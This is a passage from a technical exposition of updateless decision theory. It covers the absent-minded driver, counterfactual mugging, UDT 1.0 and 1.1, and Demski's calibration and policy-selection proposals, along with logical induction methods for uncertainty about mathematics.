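(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now she is at an exit. Under her plan she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so she might give probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose she considers switching to a new probability q, which she would also use at any later exit. If she is at the first exit, q is worth 4q − 3q². If she is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Her expected payoff is

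0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²,

which is highest at q = 1/3. She wants to change her plan, although she still wants the same things and has learned nothing she did not expect.

A naive driver who makes this switch at every exit averages 4(1/3) − 3(1/9) = 1. A sophisticated driver looks for a probability that she would still endorse at an exit, given the beliefs that probability implies. Only 4/9 qualifies, and it averages about 1.19. A resolute driver keeps to 2/3 and averages 1.33.

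This may not be a real conflict. The driver calculates as if she could change her choice at both exits at once. If she treats the other exit as fixed at 2/3, continuing from the first exit is worth (1/3) · 4 + (2/3) · 1 = 2. Her expected payoff is then 0.6 · 2q + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 for any q, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. Her probabilities are also open to question. Every journey passes at least one exit, so she arguably learns nothing about which journey she is on by reaching one. If she keeps her original probabilities for the three journeys, she still values q at 4q − 3q², and the plan still looks best.

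### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a conflict that arises without memory loss or a change in preferences. Demski and colleagues use a version with smaller sums, in which Omega, an imaginary being that predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

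| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −10 | +100 | 45 |
| Refuse on heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money. Paying now would cost the agent 10 dollars and gain it nothing, even though the policy of paying had an expected value 45 dollars higher than the policy of refusing before the toss.

Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract forcing it to pay. It will never meet Omega again, so it can't be building a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a branching universe, so the agent can't reason that another version of itself is collecting the reward.

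Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they have seen heads, but would have agreed earlier. A causal agent would agree if asked before Omega had examined it, because its commitment would then affect Omega's prediction. After that, it refuses even if it has not yet seen the coin. An evidential agent agrees until it sees heads, provided it treats its own choice as evidence about what Omega predicts. If approached early enough, either agent would give up to 45 dollars to have someone force its later self to pay.

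### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Updateless decision theory does without the contract. Let o be an observation, a an action and π a policy, and let π* be the agent's name for the policy it actually follows. Write E for expected utility under the prior. The updateful evidential rule and Dai's two updateless rules are then:

Evidential: π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | o and π*(o) = a)

UDT 1.0: π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a)

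UDT 1.1: π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π)

UDT 1.0 differs from the evidential rule only in that the agent doesn't use the observation o to rule anything out. It still uses o to identify which response it is choosing. After heads, the evidential agent compares −10 for paying with 0 for refusing, so it refuses. The UDT 1.0 agent compares 0.5 · (−10) + 0.5 · 100 = 45 with 0, so it pays.

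Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes this in terms of programs. The agent is an algorithm S, and the world is a program that may contain S, or other programs whose outputs depend logically on what S returns. When S receives an input, it considers how the world program would run if S returned each possible output on that input. In the mugging, the world program runs once with heads and once with tails, and S gives each run a weight of one half. Dai left the hard part, supplying the probabilities, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

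Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates both versions and writes this subroutine as an explicit function M. In UDT 1.0, M gives the probability of each possible history of the world programs if the algorithm returned output Y on input X. In UDT 1.1, it gives the probability of each history if the algorithm followed a given policy. The definitions require M's values to be probabilities but do not specify how to calculate them. An agent that knows its own program would need logical counterfactuals to calculate them, and the formulas assume these are already available.

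In 2010, Dai found a counterexample to his assumption that choosing each action by the UDT 1.0 rule would produce the best policy. He had assumed this because the rule accounts for how different runs of the same algorithm are related. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with two buttons. Someone asks an agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

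Suppose the agent's prior gives probability r to the other press being red, whichever button it presses now. Pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so red is better when

5r > 10 − 10r, that is, when r > 2/3.

At r = 0.9, pressing red is worth $4.50 and pressing green is worth $1. If the agent expects to press red both times, it does so and earns $5. Its expectations turn out to be correct, so it has no reason to change them. UDT 1.1 instead compares whole policies. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing, so it chooses green twice.

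The agent would have chosen green under UDT 1.0 too if nobody had told it which press was which, because it would have made the same observation in both situations and one choice would have determined both presses. The absent-minded driver likewise cannot tell one exit from the other, so if UDT 1.0 can choose a probability of continuing as its response to "I am at an exit", it chooses 2/3.

The disadvantage of UDT 1.1 is that the agent must search a very large number of policies. An agent that sees ten coin tosses and then chooses between two actions has 1,024 possible observations and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, more than 10³⁰⁸. It needs to find the best policy only once, because the calculation does not depend on what it observes. But Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that works out every response in one large calculation, because a realistic agent has to do new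 thinking in new situations.

### When an updateless agent acts on its evidence

An updateless agent still uses what it sees. In an example of Dai's, an agent gives a probability of red before each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders assigns red a probability of 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that conditioned on the draws would reach the same probabilities, but this agent never conditions. Its prediction after two red balls affects its score only in the orders that begin with two red balls, so the best prediction is the one with the highest average score over those orders.

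Demski and colleagues state the general condition. Divide the possibilities into branches, one for each observation o. If φ says what the agent does in one branch, then

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o).

Suppose φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the branches or on the expected utility in any other branch. Then the agent can only improve the expected utility in the branch where it acts, so it does what an updateful agent would do. In counterfactual mugging, the two approaches lead to different actions because the action on heads changes the payoff on tails.

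They then vary the mugging so that Omega's coin is biased, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega shows the agent n demonstration flips. If k of them land heads, the probability h of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

In Version A, when the coin lands tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after the same demonstration. The agent's response to a particular demonstration then matters only where that demonstration occurs, so paying is better if

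−10h + 100(1 − h) > 0, that is, if h < 10/11.

After eight heads in eight flips, h is 9/10 and paying is worth 1 dollar on average. After nine heads in nine flips, h is 10/11 and paying is worth the same as refusing. After ten heads in ten flips, h is 11/12, and the agent refuses because paying would lose about 83 cents on average. The agent's decision thus depends on the demonstration flips but still not on the result of the final toss.

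In Version B, when the coin lands tails, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying, summed over every demonstration it might have seen. The earlier example of ten heads in ten flips has a prior probability of 1/11. A policy of paying in this case costs 10 · (1/11) · (11/12) ≈ 0.83 dollars on average. It also raises the probability of the reward by 1/11 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the flips showed. Tails has a prior probability of 1/2, so this is worth 0.5 · 100 · (1/11) ≈ 4.55 dollars on average. The same comparison favours paying after any demonstration, so the agent always pays. The agent should let the flips affect its choice only if they also affect Omega's prediction.

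### Accepting a known loss

Many philosophers think it is irrational to pay Omega once the coin has landed heads. Will MacAskill has defended the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will yield should take the one that yields most. Schwarz makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and his cases also apply to UDT. In one, a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay a dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. They would probably not have been blackmailed if they were the sort of person who refuses, but they can't change the fact that they have been.

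An updateless agent refuses in this case only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. Suppose ruin costs 100,000 dollars, and the blackmailer misjudges people with probability ε. An agent that would pay loses 1 dollar with probability 1 − ε, while an agent that would refuse loses 100,000 dollars with probability ε. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if ε is below about one in 100,000. An agent that adopts this policy refuses even when the blackmailer has misjudged it, and so loses 100,000 dollars when it could have paid 1.

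Defenders of such policies point out that agents who follow them do better on average. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. Those who refuse do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent might reasonably count this, but notes that the engineer could get the same behaviour from a causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. He also imagines an environment that punishes agents for using functional decision theory, where an engineer would be wise to choose a different theory.

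In another of his cases, a man deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them, and he ends up miserable even though he already exists. UDT makes the same recommendation if its prior treats the father's and son's choices as outputs of one policy.

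In Schwarz's blackmail case, the updateless agent does badly in the situation it is actually in but well on average. Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev independently proposed a variant of the mugging without this trade-off. Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands, and rewards the agent if it would have paid on the other result. With the sums used above, an agent that pays ends up with 90 dollars either way, and an agent that refuses gets nothing. A critic can still object that the reward is already settled when the agent chooses, so refusing would save it 10 dollars, but she can no longer object that the updateless agent loses money in the real world to benefit a world that never existed.

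### Whether policies and actions are separate questions

One could try to settle the dispute by saying that both sides are right, but about different questions. The best policy is to pay, while the best action after heads is to refuse. MacAskill has expressed a similar view, and Cole Wyeth separates theories of action from theories of policy.

Schwarz gives a reason to think that only the question about actions matters to an agent making a choice. In an example he takes from Arif Ahmed, an agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the predictor was right. The opaque box holds $100 if the prediction was "one box", and the transparent box is empty. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

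| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

The predictor is very reliable, so once the agent has taken its boxes, it should bet "right". But each plan that ends with this bet does worse than some other plan, whichever forecast the predictor made. For example, taking one box and betting "right" always does worse than taking both boxes and betting "wrong". Ahmed uses this as an argument against causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both choices at once, so whole plans are not among its options, and it should treat its later choice as it would another person's. Similarly, two players who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought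 that about alone.

But the agent and its later self are closer than two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a February 2026 reply, Demski argues that an agent is a large collection of decisions that share a purpose, much as the parts of an animal work together. Good advice for such an agent should not set its decisions against each other, as refusing Omega does, because the agent before the toss would pay to stop its later self from refusing.

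Demski allows an exception. An agent might care only about the real world, and regard the result of the coin toss as part of what determines which outcomes it cares about. Its heads and tails selves then have different interests. Paying would cost the heads self 10 dollars to benefit the tails self, so the agent could refuse without working against itself. Demski has not fully worked out this idea, but it lets an agent be updateful about some facts and updateless about others.

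### Calibrated decision problems

The rest of Demski's reply concerns what a decision problem is. Critics usually describe one by listing what the agent believes when it chooses and what it can do. Demski calls this a decision-point. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function's output can depend on coin tosses and on what the procedure would do at several decision-points, but not on the procedure's source code.

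Counterfactual mugging fits this definition. The function tosses a coin and checks whether the procedure pays when it sees heads and Omega asks for money. If it does, the function subtracts 10 from the procedure's score if the coin landed heads and adds 100 if it landed tails, for an average of 45. Schwarz's environment that punishes agents for using a particular theory doesn't fit, because the function can respond only to what a procedure chooses.

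Some familiar examples also make assumptions that can't hold for agents using certain decision procedures. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. But if every agent in the problem follows it, they all smoke, with or without the lesion, and smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory therefore can't believe both that the statistics are correct and that they apply to it. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it assigns to agents using that procedure match what happens when they face the problem. The smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for causal decision theory, so he thinks it is unfair to judge the theory by this problem.

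He considers two ways to make this exact. Observation calibration requires, roughly, that an agent's beliefs after an observation match the cases in which that observation is true. But when the coin has landed tails, Omega may still consider how the agent would respond to seeing heads. Subjective-state calibration requires the agent's beliefs to be right in these hypothetical cases too. An agent that sees heads then can't be certain that the coin landed heads, only that it appears to have, because the agent might be in Omega's hypothetical.

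Under the stricter requirement, even an updateful agent has a reason to pay. The function calls the agent once after heads and once, hypothetically, after tails, so the agent should assign probability 0.5 to each case. If it wants the real agent to have more money, paying has an expected value of 0.5 · (−10) + 0.5 · 100 = 45. To refuse, it would have to be certain that it is not hypothetical, and it would be wrong in half of the cases.

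Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he might come to think the two are equally general. If we accept observation calibration and judge a procedure by its average utility, paying Omega is the right answer. This won't persuade Schwarz, who grants that an engineer might judge by averages but denies that this makes the individual choice rational. Calibration is also an idealisation, since real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances. Demski thinks guarantees about learning should eventually replace it.

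UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem does not provide. Causal and evidential agents can choose using only what they believe and want when they decide. So although some updateless procedure is optimal for each observation-calibrated problem, Demski acknowledges that no single one is optimal for all of them. This is a minor problem if the agent already has a prior, as AIXI does.

A comment on Nesov's post shows that the best policy can depend on the prior by introducing No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose No-mega pays 100 dollars, and let n be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − n) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100n, so paying is better only if n is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateless agent whose prior put n at one half would refuse to pay even after meeting Omega.

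The policy is harder to accept when the same evidence arrives repeatedly. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega makes the same offer every week, always based on the same coin toss. An agent that pays 10 dollars each time has lost 1,000 dollars by the hundredth week, and it can never receive a reward because the coin landed heads. Under the prior, the policy is still worth 45 dollars a week, so UDT keeps paying as long as Omega keeps asking.

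## Extending updateless choice to mathematical uncertainty

Omega could base its offer on a distant decimal digit of pi instead of a coin flip. It would ask the agent for 10 dollars if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega would give the agent 100 dollars, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Researchers call such a digit a logical coin, and the forum post *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls the problem "counterlogical mugging".

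An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each result a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars, as it was with the coin. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent has time to check this before it answers.

### Why a digit is not like a coin

The updateless agent paid in the original problem because its prior gave tails a probability of one half. A prior that follows the standard axioms can't treat the digit this way, because it gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth, including the fact that this digit is odd. Under that prior, a policy of paying is worth −$10 and a policy of refusing is worth $0, so a logically omniscient UDT agent refuses. To justify paying, an agent has to use the beliefs it held before it had thought long enough to know the digit.

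It is also hard for the agent to choose a policy without learning the digit. The agent learns the result of a coin toss through an input such as a camera, and UDT evaluates policies without using that input. But evaluating policies takes calculation, and the agent might work out the digit in the process.

A better theory of logical counterfactuals would not solve this problem. As Demski explains in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), even a correct theory would not imply that, if the agent paid, an odd digit might turn out to be even. The agent's only reason to pay comes from before it knew the digit.

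In 2012, Slepnev argued for treating mathematical probabilities updatelessly. According to *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, he and Christiano suggested an algorithm called UDT 1.5 at a 2013 workshop.

One could settle for an agent that is updateless about its observations but always uses the results of its calculations. It would turn down Omega's offer, which may not matter much if such offers are rare. But it would also do badly in a variant of Newcomb's problem.

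### Agent simulates predictor

In this variant, the predictor is a slow program, and the agent has time to run it and see its forecast before choosing. The agent then knows what the opaque box holds, and it takes both boxes because this yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about the agent's program in general terms and establish that the agent will learn the forecast and then take both boxes whatever it is. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler agent that always takes one box gets $1 million.

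In the original problem, the agent has more computing time, and the predictor has a stronger formal theory that lets it prove what the agent will do. A logical inductor (the process from an earlier section that sets prices for mathematical sentences) learns to trust stronger theories if it runs for long enough. Demski's December 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* therefore describes the problem using only computing time. The agent and the predictor use the same inductor, but the agent can run it for longer.

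Suppose the predictor puts 1,000,000q dollars in the opaque box, where q is the probability it assigns to the agent taking only that box. The agent calculates q and sees that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more. If the agent therefore takes both boxes every time it meets such a problem, the predictor learns to expect this, q falls towards 0, and the agent earns about 1,000 dollars each time. If the agent reliably took only the opaque box, q would approach 1 and it would earn about a million dollars each time.

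### Choosing a policy with a short run

Demski's solution, policy selection, runs the same inductor for two different lengths of time. Suppose the agent faces problem n and can run its inductor for n days. Let f(n) be a much smaller number, such as the square root of n.

1. The agent runs the inductor for f(n) days.
2. It lists a finite number of policies. Each is a program that will take the inductor's prices on day n as its input and return an action.
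3. Using the prices from day f(n), it calculates its expected utility conditional on following each policy. It picks the best one, except that it sometimes explores by picking a policy in a way that the day-f(n) prices cannot predict.
4. It continues running the inductor until day n.
5. It gives the day-n prices to the chosen policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

If n is 1,000,000 and f(n) is its square root, the agent picks a policy using its beliefs from day 1,000, and that policy can use its beliefs from day 1,000,000. This is like UDT 1.1, in which an agent chooses a whole policy under its prior, except that here the day-f(n) beliefs serve as the prior and the day-n beliefs as the observation.

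Many useful policies are short programs that leave most of the computation to the longer run. For example, one policy takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to the day-n prices, and another takes one box regardless of those prices.

The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must not grow too quickly. The highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. A trader who notices this can profit by betting against all the policies with the highest estimates, which corrects the prices. The trader can only do this if the list is short enough to process in time. Demski thinks some growth rate works, but he did not calculate one.

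Exploration eventually corrects false beliefs about neglected policies, so the agent learns to take the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem. Exploratory choices can't be predicted from the day-f(n) prices, but a predictor that runs the inductor for longer can foresee them and respond as it would to deliberate choices. This gives some reason to hope that exploration will not mislead the agent the way it did in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem.

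### What the first run must not know

In the mugging with a digit of pi, policy selection converges to paying if the digit is too hard to predict by day f(n). At that point the agent assigns a probability of about one half to the digit being odd, so a policy of paying looks 45 dollars better than a policy of refusing. By day n the agent may know that the digit is odd, but it still follows the policy.

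In the problem with the slow predictor, the agent has to choose its policy early enough for the predictor to work out its choice. Suppose the agent chooses on day 1,000, the predictor runs the inductor until day 10,000, and the agent runs it until day 1,000,000. (These figures are illustrative, since the results hold in the limit.) On day 1,000 the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it expects the forecast to match its policy, so it chooses to take one box. If it waited until day 100,000 to choose, it would already know the forecast and would take both boxes.

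If the predictor instead put in the full million whenever q was at least 0.95, a policy of taking one box 96 per cent of the time would earn 1,000,040 dollars on average, slightly more than always taking one. The policy can get the randomness it needs from self-referential sentences that the predictor can't foresee.

Policy selection also leads the share-trading agent from an earlier section to refuse the demand for 100 million dollars. The probability of a scandal is the same whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, so paying has no advantage.

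The results are less clear when the agent must not know something more basic than a forecast. In another of Demski's examples, a programmer examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but would rather plant them than never exist. Policy selection leads it to plant them only if it doesn't know on day f(n) whether it exists. If the inductor starts with data from the agent's camera, the agent can infer that it exists before it picks a policy, and then has no reason to plant.

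### How long the first run should be

A shorter first run lets the agent remain updateless about easier calculations, but the agent must then choose its policy using worse beliefs. If h is the day-f(n) probability that Omega's digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth 100 − 110h dollars. An inductor that had barely started might set h at 0.95 despite knowing nothing about the digit. Paying would then seem to lose 4.50 dollars on average, so the agent would refuse.

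Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that wants to pay Omega even when the digit is easy to calculate has to take some strange possibilities seriously. He objects that policy selection gives no guidance about when to stop the first run. The run should last until the inductor's beliefs are sensible but end before the inductor learns anything the agent ought to be updateless about, and these requirements may conflict.

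For this reason he calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The method also commits the agent to a policy after the first run, so further thought can't change the policy. A commenter suggested adding an even shorter run, of f(f(n)) days, to decide how to choose the policy from the day-f(n) prices. But the choice would then depend on even less informed beliefs, and somebody would still have to choose f.

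Policy selection also appears to fail at Troll Bridge. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it to explore. Suppose the agent has proved by day f(n) that crossing leads to an explosion. If its prices reflect that proof, it crosses only when it explores, so crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If f grows more slowly, the agent only finds this proof later. Demski had not checked the argument in detail.

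He draws one lesson about logical counterfactuals, which is that an agent inside a decision problem can't swap itself for another agent, as an outsider can in imagination. The nearest it can get is to return to a time when it didn't yet know what it would do, and condition on different policies. Each length of run gives a different view of what the policies would lead to. He considers none of these views the correct one, although some have most of the properties people expect of a counterfactual.

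### Judging strategies by their average record

Demski's earlier proposal in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes a solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals instead of using a short first run. The agent can then calculate what it would have earned in each past problem if it had followed a different strategy throughout.

Average decision theory places each decision in an infinite sequence of problems. The agent has a finite set of strategies and a small number ε. Before each problem, it calculates the average payoff each strategy would have earned so far. It switches only if another strategy's average exceeds its current strategy's by more than ε.

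For example, suppose Omega uses the decimal digits of pi in order. The first ten are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which seven are odd and three are even. Paying would have lost 70 dollars on the odd digits and gained 300 on the even ones, an average gain of 23 dollars per digit, while refusing would have earned nothing. If odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, as mathematicians believe but have not proved, the average for paying approaches 45 dollars. With a small enough ε, the agent eventually pays even if it has already calculated the digit. It doesn't have to pretend the digit might be even, because it judges paying by its record across the whole sequence.

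Demski proved that the agent's long-run average payoff is at most ε below that of the best strategy in its set, given two assumptions:

- Each strategy's average payoff converges.
- If two strategies make the same choices from some point onwards, their long-run average payoffs are equal, so early mistakes don't matter forever.

The proof is short:

1. Every strategy's running average eventually stays within ε/2 of its limit.
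2. After that, any switch takes the agent to a strategy with a higher limit, because the new strategy's running average must be more than ε above the old one's.
3. There are only finitely many strategies, so the agent eventually stops switching. The strategy it ends up with is within ε of the best, since otherwise it would switch again.
4. From then on it makes the same choices as somebody who had always used that strategy. By the second assumption, it earns the same long-run average.

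The agent can estimate the strategies' payoffs with a logical inductor instead of calculating them immediately, and the guarantee holds however long the calculations take.

But the recommendation depends on the sequence. If the sequence included only the odd digits, paying would lose 10 dollars every time, so the agent would refuse, even though Omega's present offer would be the same. Demski compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior, since both determine the range of cases the agent prepares for. He suggests using the broader sequence if there is no reason to prefer another, but he doubts that a universal one exists. The guarantee also fails if a single early decision affects all later payoffs.

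Policy selection replaces the arbitrary sequence with an arbitrary f. Both methods leave open what it means in general to be updateless about one's own calculations. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, treats policy selection as a partial version of updatelessness and questions whether the full version is achievable.

### What counts as an observation

*Understanding Trust* discusses what a full definition would need. Demski and colleagues' first concern is that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the agent has little reason to honour commitments based on them. They want an updateless agent to act on what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to, just as it acted on Omega's demonstration flips when Omega's prediction took them into account.

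With coin flips, each possible observation defines a branch. It is unclear what the branches should be when the evidence comes from thinking. An agent that thinks for another hour can change its beliefs without observing anything new. A list of the facts it established does not describe the change either, because many of its new beliefs are only probabilities based on unfinished calculations.

Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's full list of beliefs as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to every belief state the agent might reach. A logical inductor's belief state lists the price of every sentence the inductor has considered so far.

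To apply UDT, the agent needs probabilities for the belief states it might reach, but the sentences describing those states are too long for its inductor to have priced. Suppose the inductor currently prices a million sentences, none longer than a thousand characters. A sentence describing tomorrow's belief state would have to list at least a million prices, so it would be more than a million characters long. The inductor will price longer sentences later, but by then its belief states will also take longer to describe.

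### Bayesian logical induction

Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to assign the missing probabilities, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. He starts with a logical inductor whose prices follow the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, not just in the limit. On a given day, a sentence is small if the inductor's traders can bet on it and large otherwise. No trader can profit from the price of a sentence it doesn't trade, so Eisenstat can give large sentences any prices without violating the logical induction criterion. He uses this freedom to make each day's change in beliefs equivalent to conditioning on an observation.

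Let Qₙ be the original inductor's prices on day n and Pₙ the adjusted ones. Let R be a complete list of prices, with R(φ) as the price it gives to φ. The sentence "Qₙ₊₁ = R" states that tomorrow's price list will be R, so it is large today. Leaving aside some rounding, which keeps the number of possible lists finite, the adjusted prices must meet four requirements:

1. Small sentences keep their original prices, so Pₙ(φ) = Qₙ(φ).
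2. If the agent learned a later price list, it would adopt the prices in it. So Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = R) = R(φ) for any later day m.
3. If it learned several later price lists, it would adopt the latest.
4. Today's price for a sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities: Pₙ(φ) = Σ Pₙ(Qₙ₊₁ = R) · R(φ).

Suppose the price of "the digit is odd" is 0.5 today, and tomorrow's price list will be one of two, the first pricing the sentence at 0.8 and the second at 0.3. The fourth requirement gives the first list a probability of 0.4, because 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.5. The same two probabilities must also make tomorrow's possible prices average to today's price for every other sentence. If the first list is right, the price rises to 0.8, which is the price the agent would have reached today by conditioning on that list. So one can describe a day of thinking as observing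 a price list and conditioning on it, which gives UDT an observation to use.

The adjusted prices still form a logical inductor because they agree with the original prices on small sentences. This holds only if the rounding gets finer quickly enough and the prover that supplies the inductor with theorems also supplies each day's actual price list. Demski and colleagues leave out some of these details.

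The agent can always meet the four requirements, but one way of doing so is useless. It could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average in the fourth requirement would then have only one term and would be correct. But the agent would be giving probability 0 to any change in price. Its small beliefs probably allow for such changes, so they would conflict with its large ones. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's requirements are incomplete.

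### Conditioning on one's response to a belief state

The agent also has to judge actions. If its observation is a belief state R, UDT 1.0 compares expected utilities conditional on sentences of the form "π*(R) = a", meaning that the agent responds to R with action a. Each of these sentences contains the whole list R, so it is large too. The agent may have learned a lot about the results of its actions, but only as small sentences, and Eisenstat's requirements do not specify how these should affect its expectations conditional on a large one. Demski and colleagues consider two further requirements that might help.

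Martín Soto proposed universal instantiation, which says that an agent should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the instance is a large sentence. For example, if an agent is 90 per cent confident that in every belief state, refusing Omega forfeits the reward, it should be at least 90 per cent confident that refusing in state R forfeits the reward. The agent can thus apply a general lesson to a belief state too long for it to have considered separately.

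Real-value coherence means that the agent's expectation of the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its expectations of each. If it expects a policy of paying Omega to cost 5 dollars and bring in 50 dollars on average, it should expect a net gain of 45 dollars. UDT depends on this property when it adds up the effects of a policy across branches.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these requirements would let UDT 1.0 work for agents with logical uncertainty. They expect this to make theorems about trust in successors more realistic, though still far from realistic, and they describe their ideas as preliminary. *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (Soto and Demski, 2023) had already specified a version of UDT based on logical induction, with additional rationality conditions of a similar kind. Demski and colleagues judge that this version was not very good, and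 it did not lead to a theorem about successors.

### Replacing the prior with several earlier selves

Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who had been helping Demski and Soto, planned *UDT1.01* (2024) as a series of ten posts on both the agent's uncertainty about mathematics and the computation needed to find a policy. UDT 1.1 has to search a huge number of policies, and Diffractor argues in the opening post that no method can avoid this if the environment may respond to the policy in any way at all. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards an agent for following exactly that policy and punishes every deviation. An agent that can cope with such environments must have a great deal of information about them hidden in its prior. Diffractor therefore restricts the environments and accepts a policy that the agent can't improve by changing any single response.

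One restriction is that the probability of each observation depends linearly on the probability of each action. With ten coin tosses and two actions, describing how every action affects every other situation then takes about two million numbers, instead of more than 10³⁰⁸. If the agent tracks only how each action affects its own expected utility, it needs about two thousand. For example, it may know from experience that keeping secrets tends to benefit it, without knowing which situations improve.

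Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. The results of long calculations are often unplanned. An agent's beliefs about what its actions affect may also be unplanned, so its earlier self can't simply decide the response for it.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, gives a general argument for thinking before choosing. Suppose an agent now values two actions at 0.5 each but expects further thought to show that one is worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. Choosing later is then worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for choosing now. More generally, the later self can pick whichever action then looks best, so its choice should be at least as good on average as any fixed action.

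The argument assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the agent expects the action to be worth later. This assumption fails when a weak predictor can see an early commitment but cannot work out what the agent will decide after more thought. This can happen with the slow predictor in Newcomb's problem. An agent that commits to one box while the predictor can still follow its reasoning gets $1,000,000, while an agent that waits gets $1,000.

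Diffractor's proposed rule divides an action's effects into three kinds and evaluates each kind with the beliefs of a different self. For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on the past, which arise when somebody predicts the action, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that the action affects. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch was real. The rule also includes a term that corrects for the special power of early commitments. In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent would use the beliefs it held just before it learned that the digit was odd, so it would not need to choose a function f in advance.

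The agent cannot instead ask what it would have believed if the digit had been even, because according to Diffractor there is no fact of the matter about that. The agent can break a commitment if the ordinary effects of breaking it turn out to be much more important than its earlier self expected.

The fifth post describes a way for a logical inductor to hold implicit beliefs about an enormous number of possibilities, which the agent can look up as needed. Diffractor calls this a critical step, but not quite enough to make a logical inductor work with UDT1.01. The algorithm itself was planned for the eighth post, but in December 2025 the series page still listed only the first five.

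## Which earlier beliefs an updateless agent should obey

Under both policy selection and Diffractor's rule, an agent judges some of its choices by earlier beliefs that it has since improved. An agent that keeps calculating has had many priors, so the advice to "follow the policy that was best under the prior" is incomplete unless it specifies which prior.

### One bad guess and many fair ones

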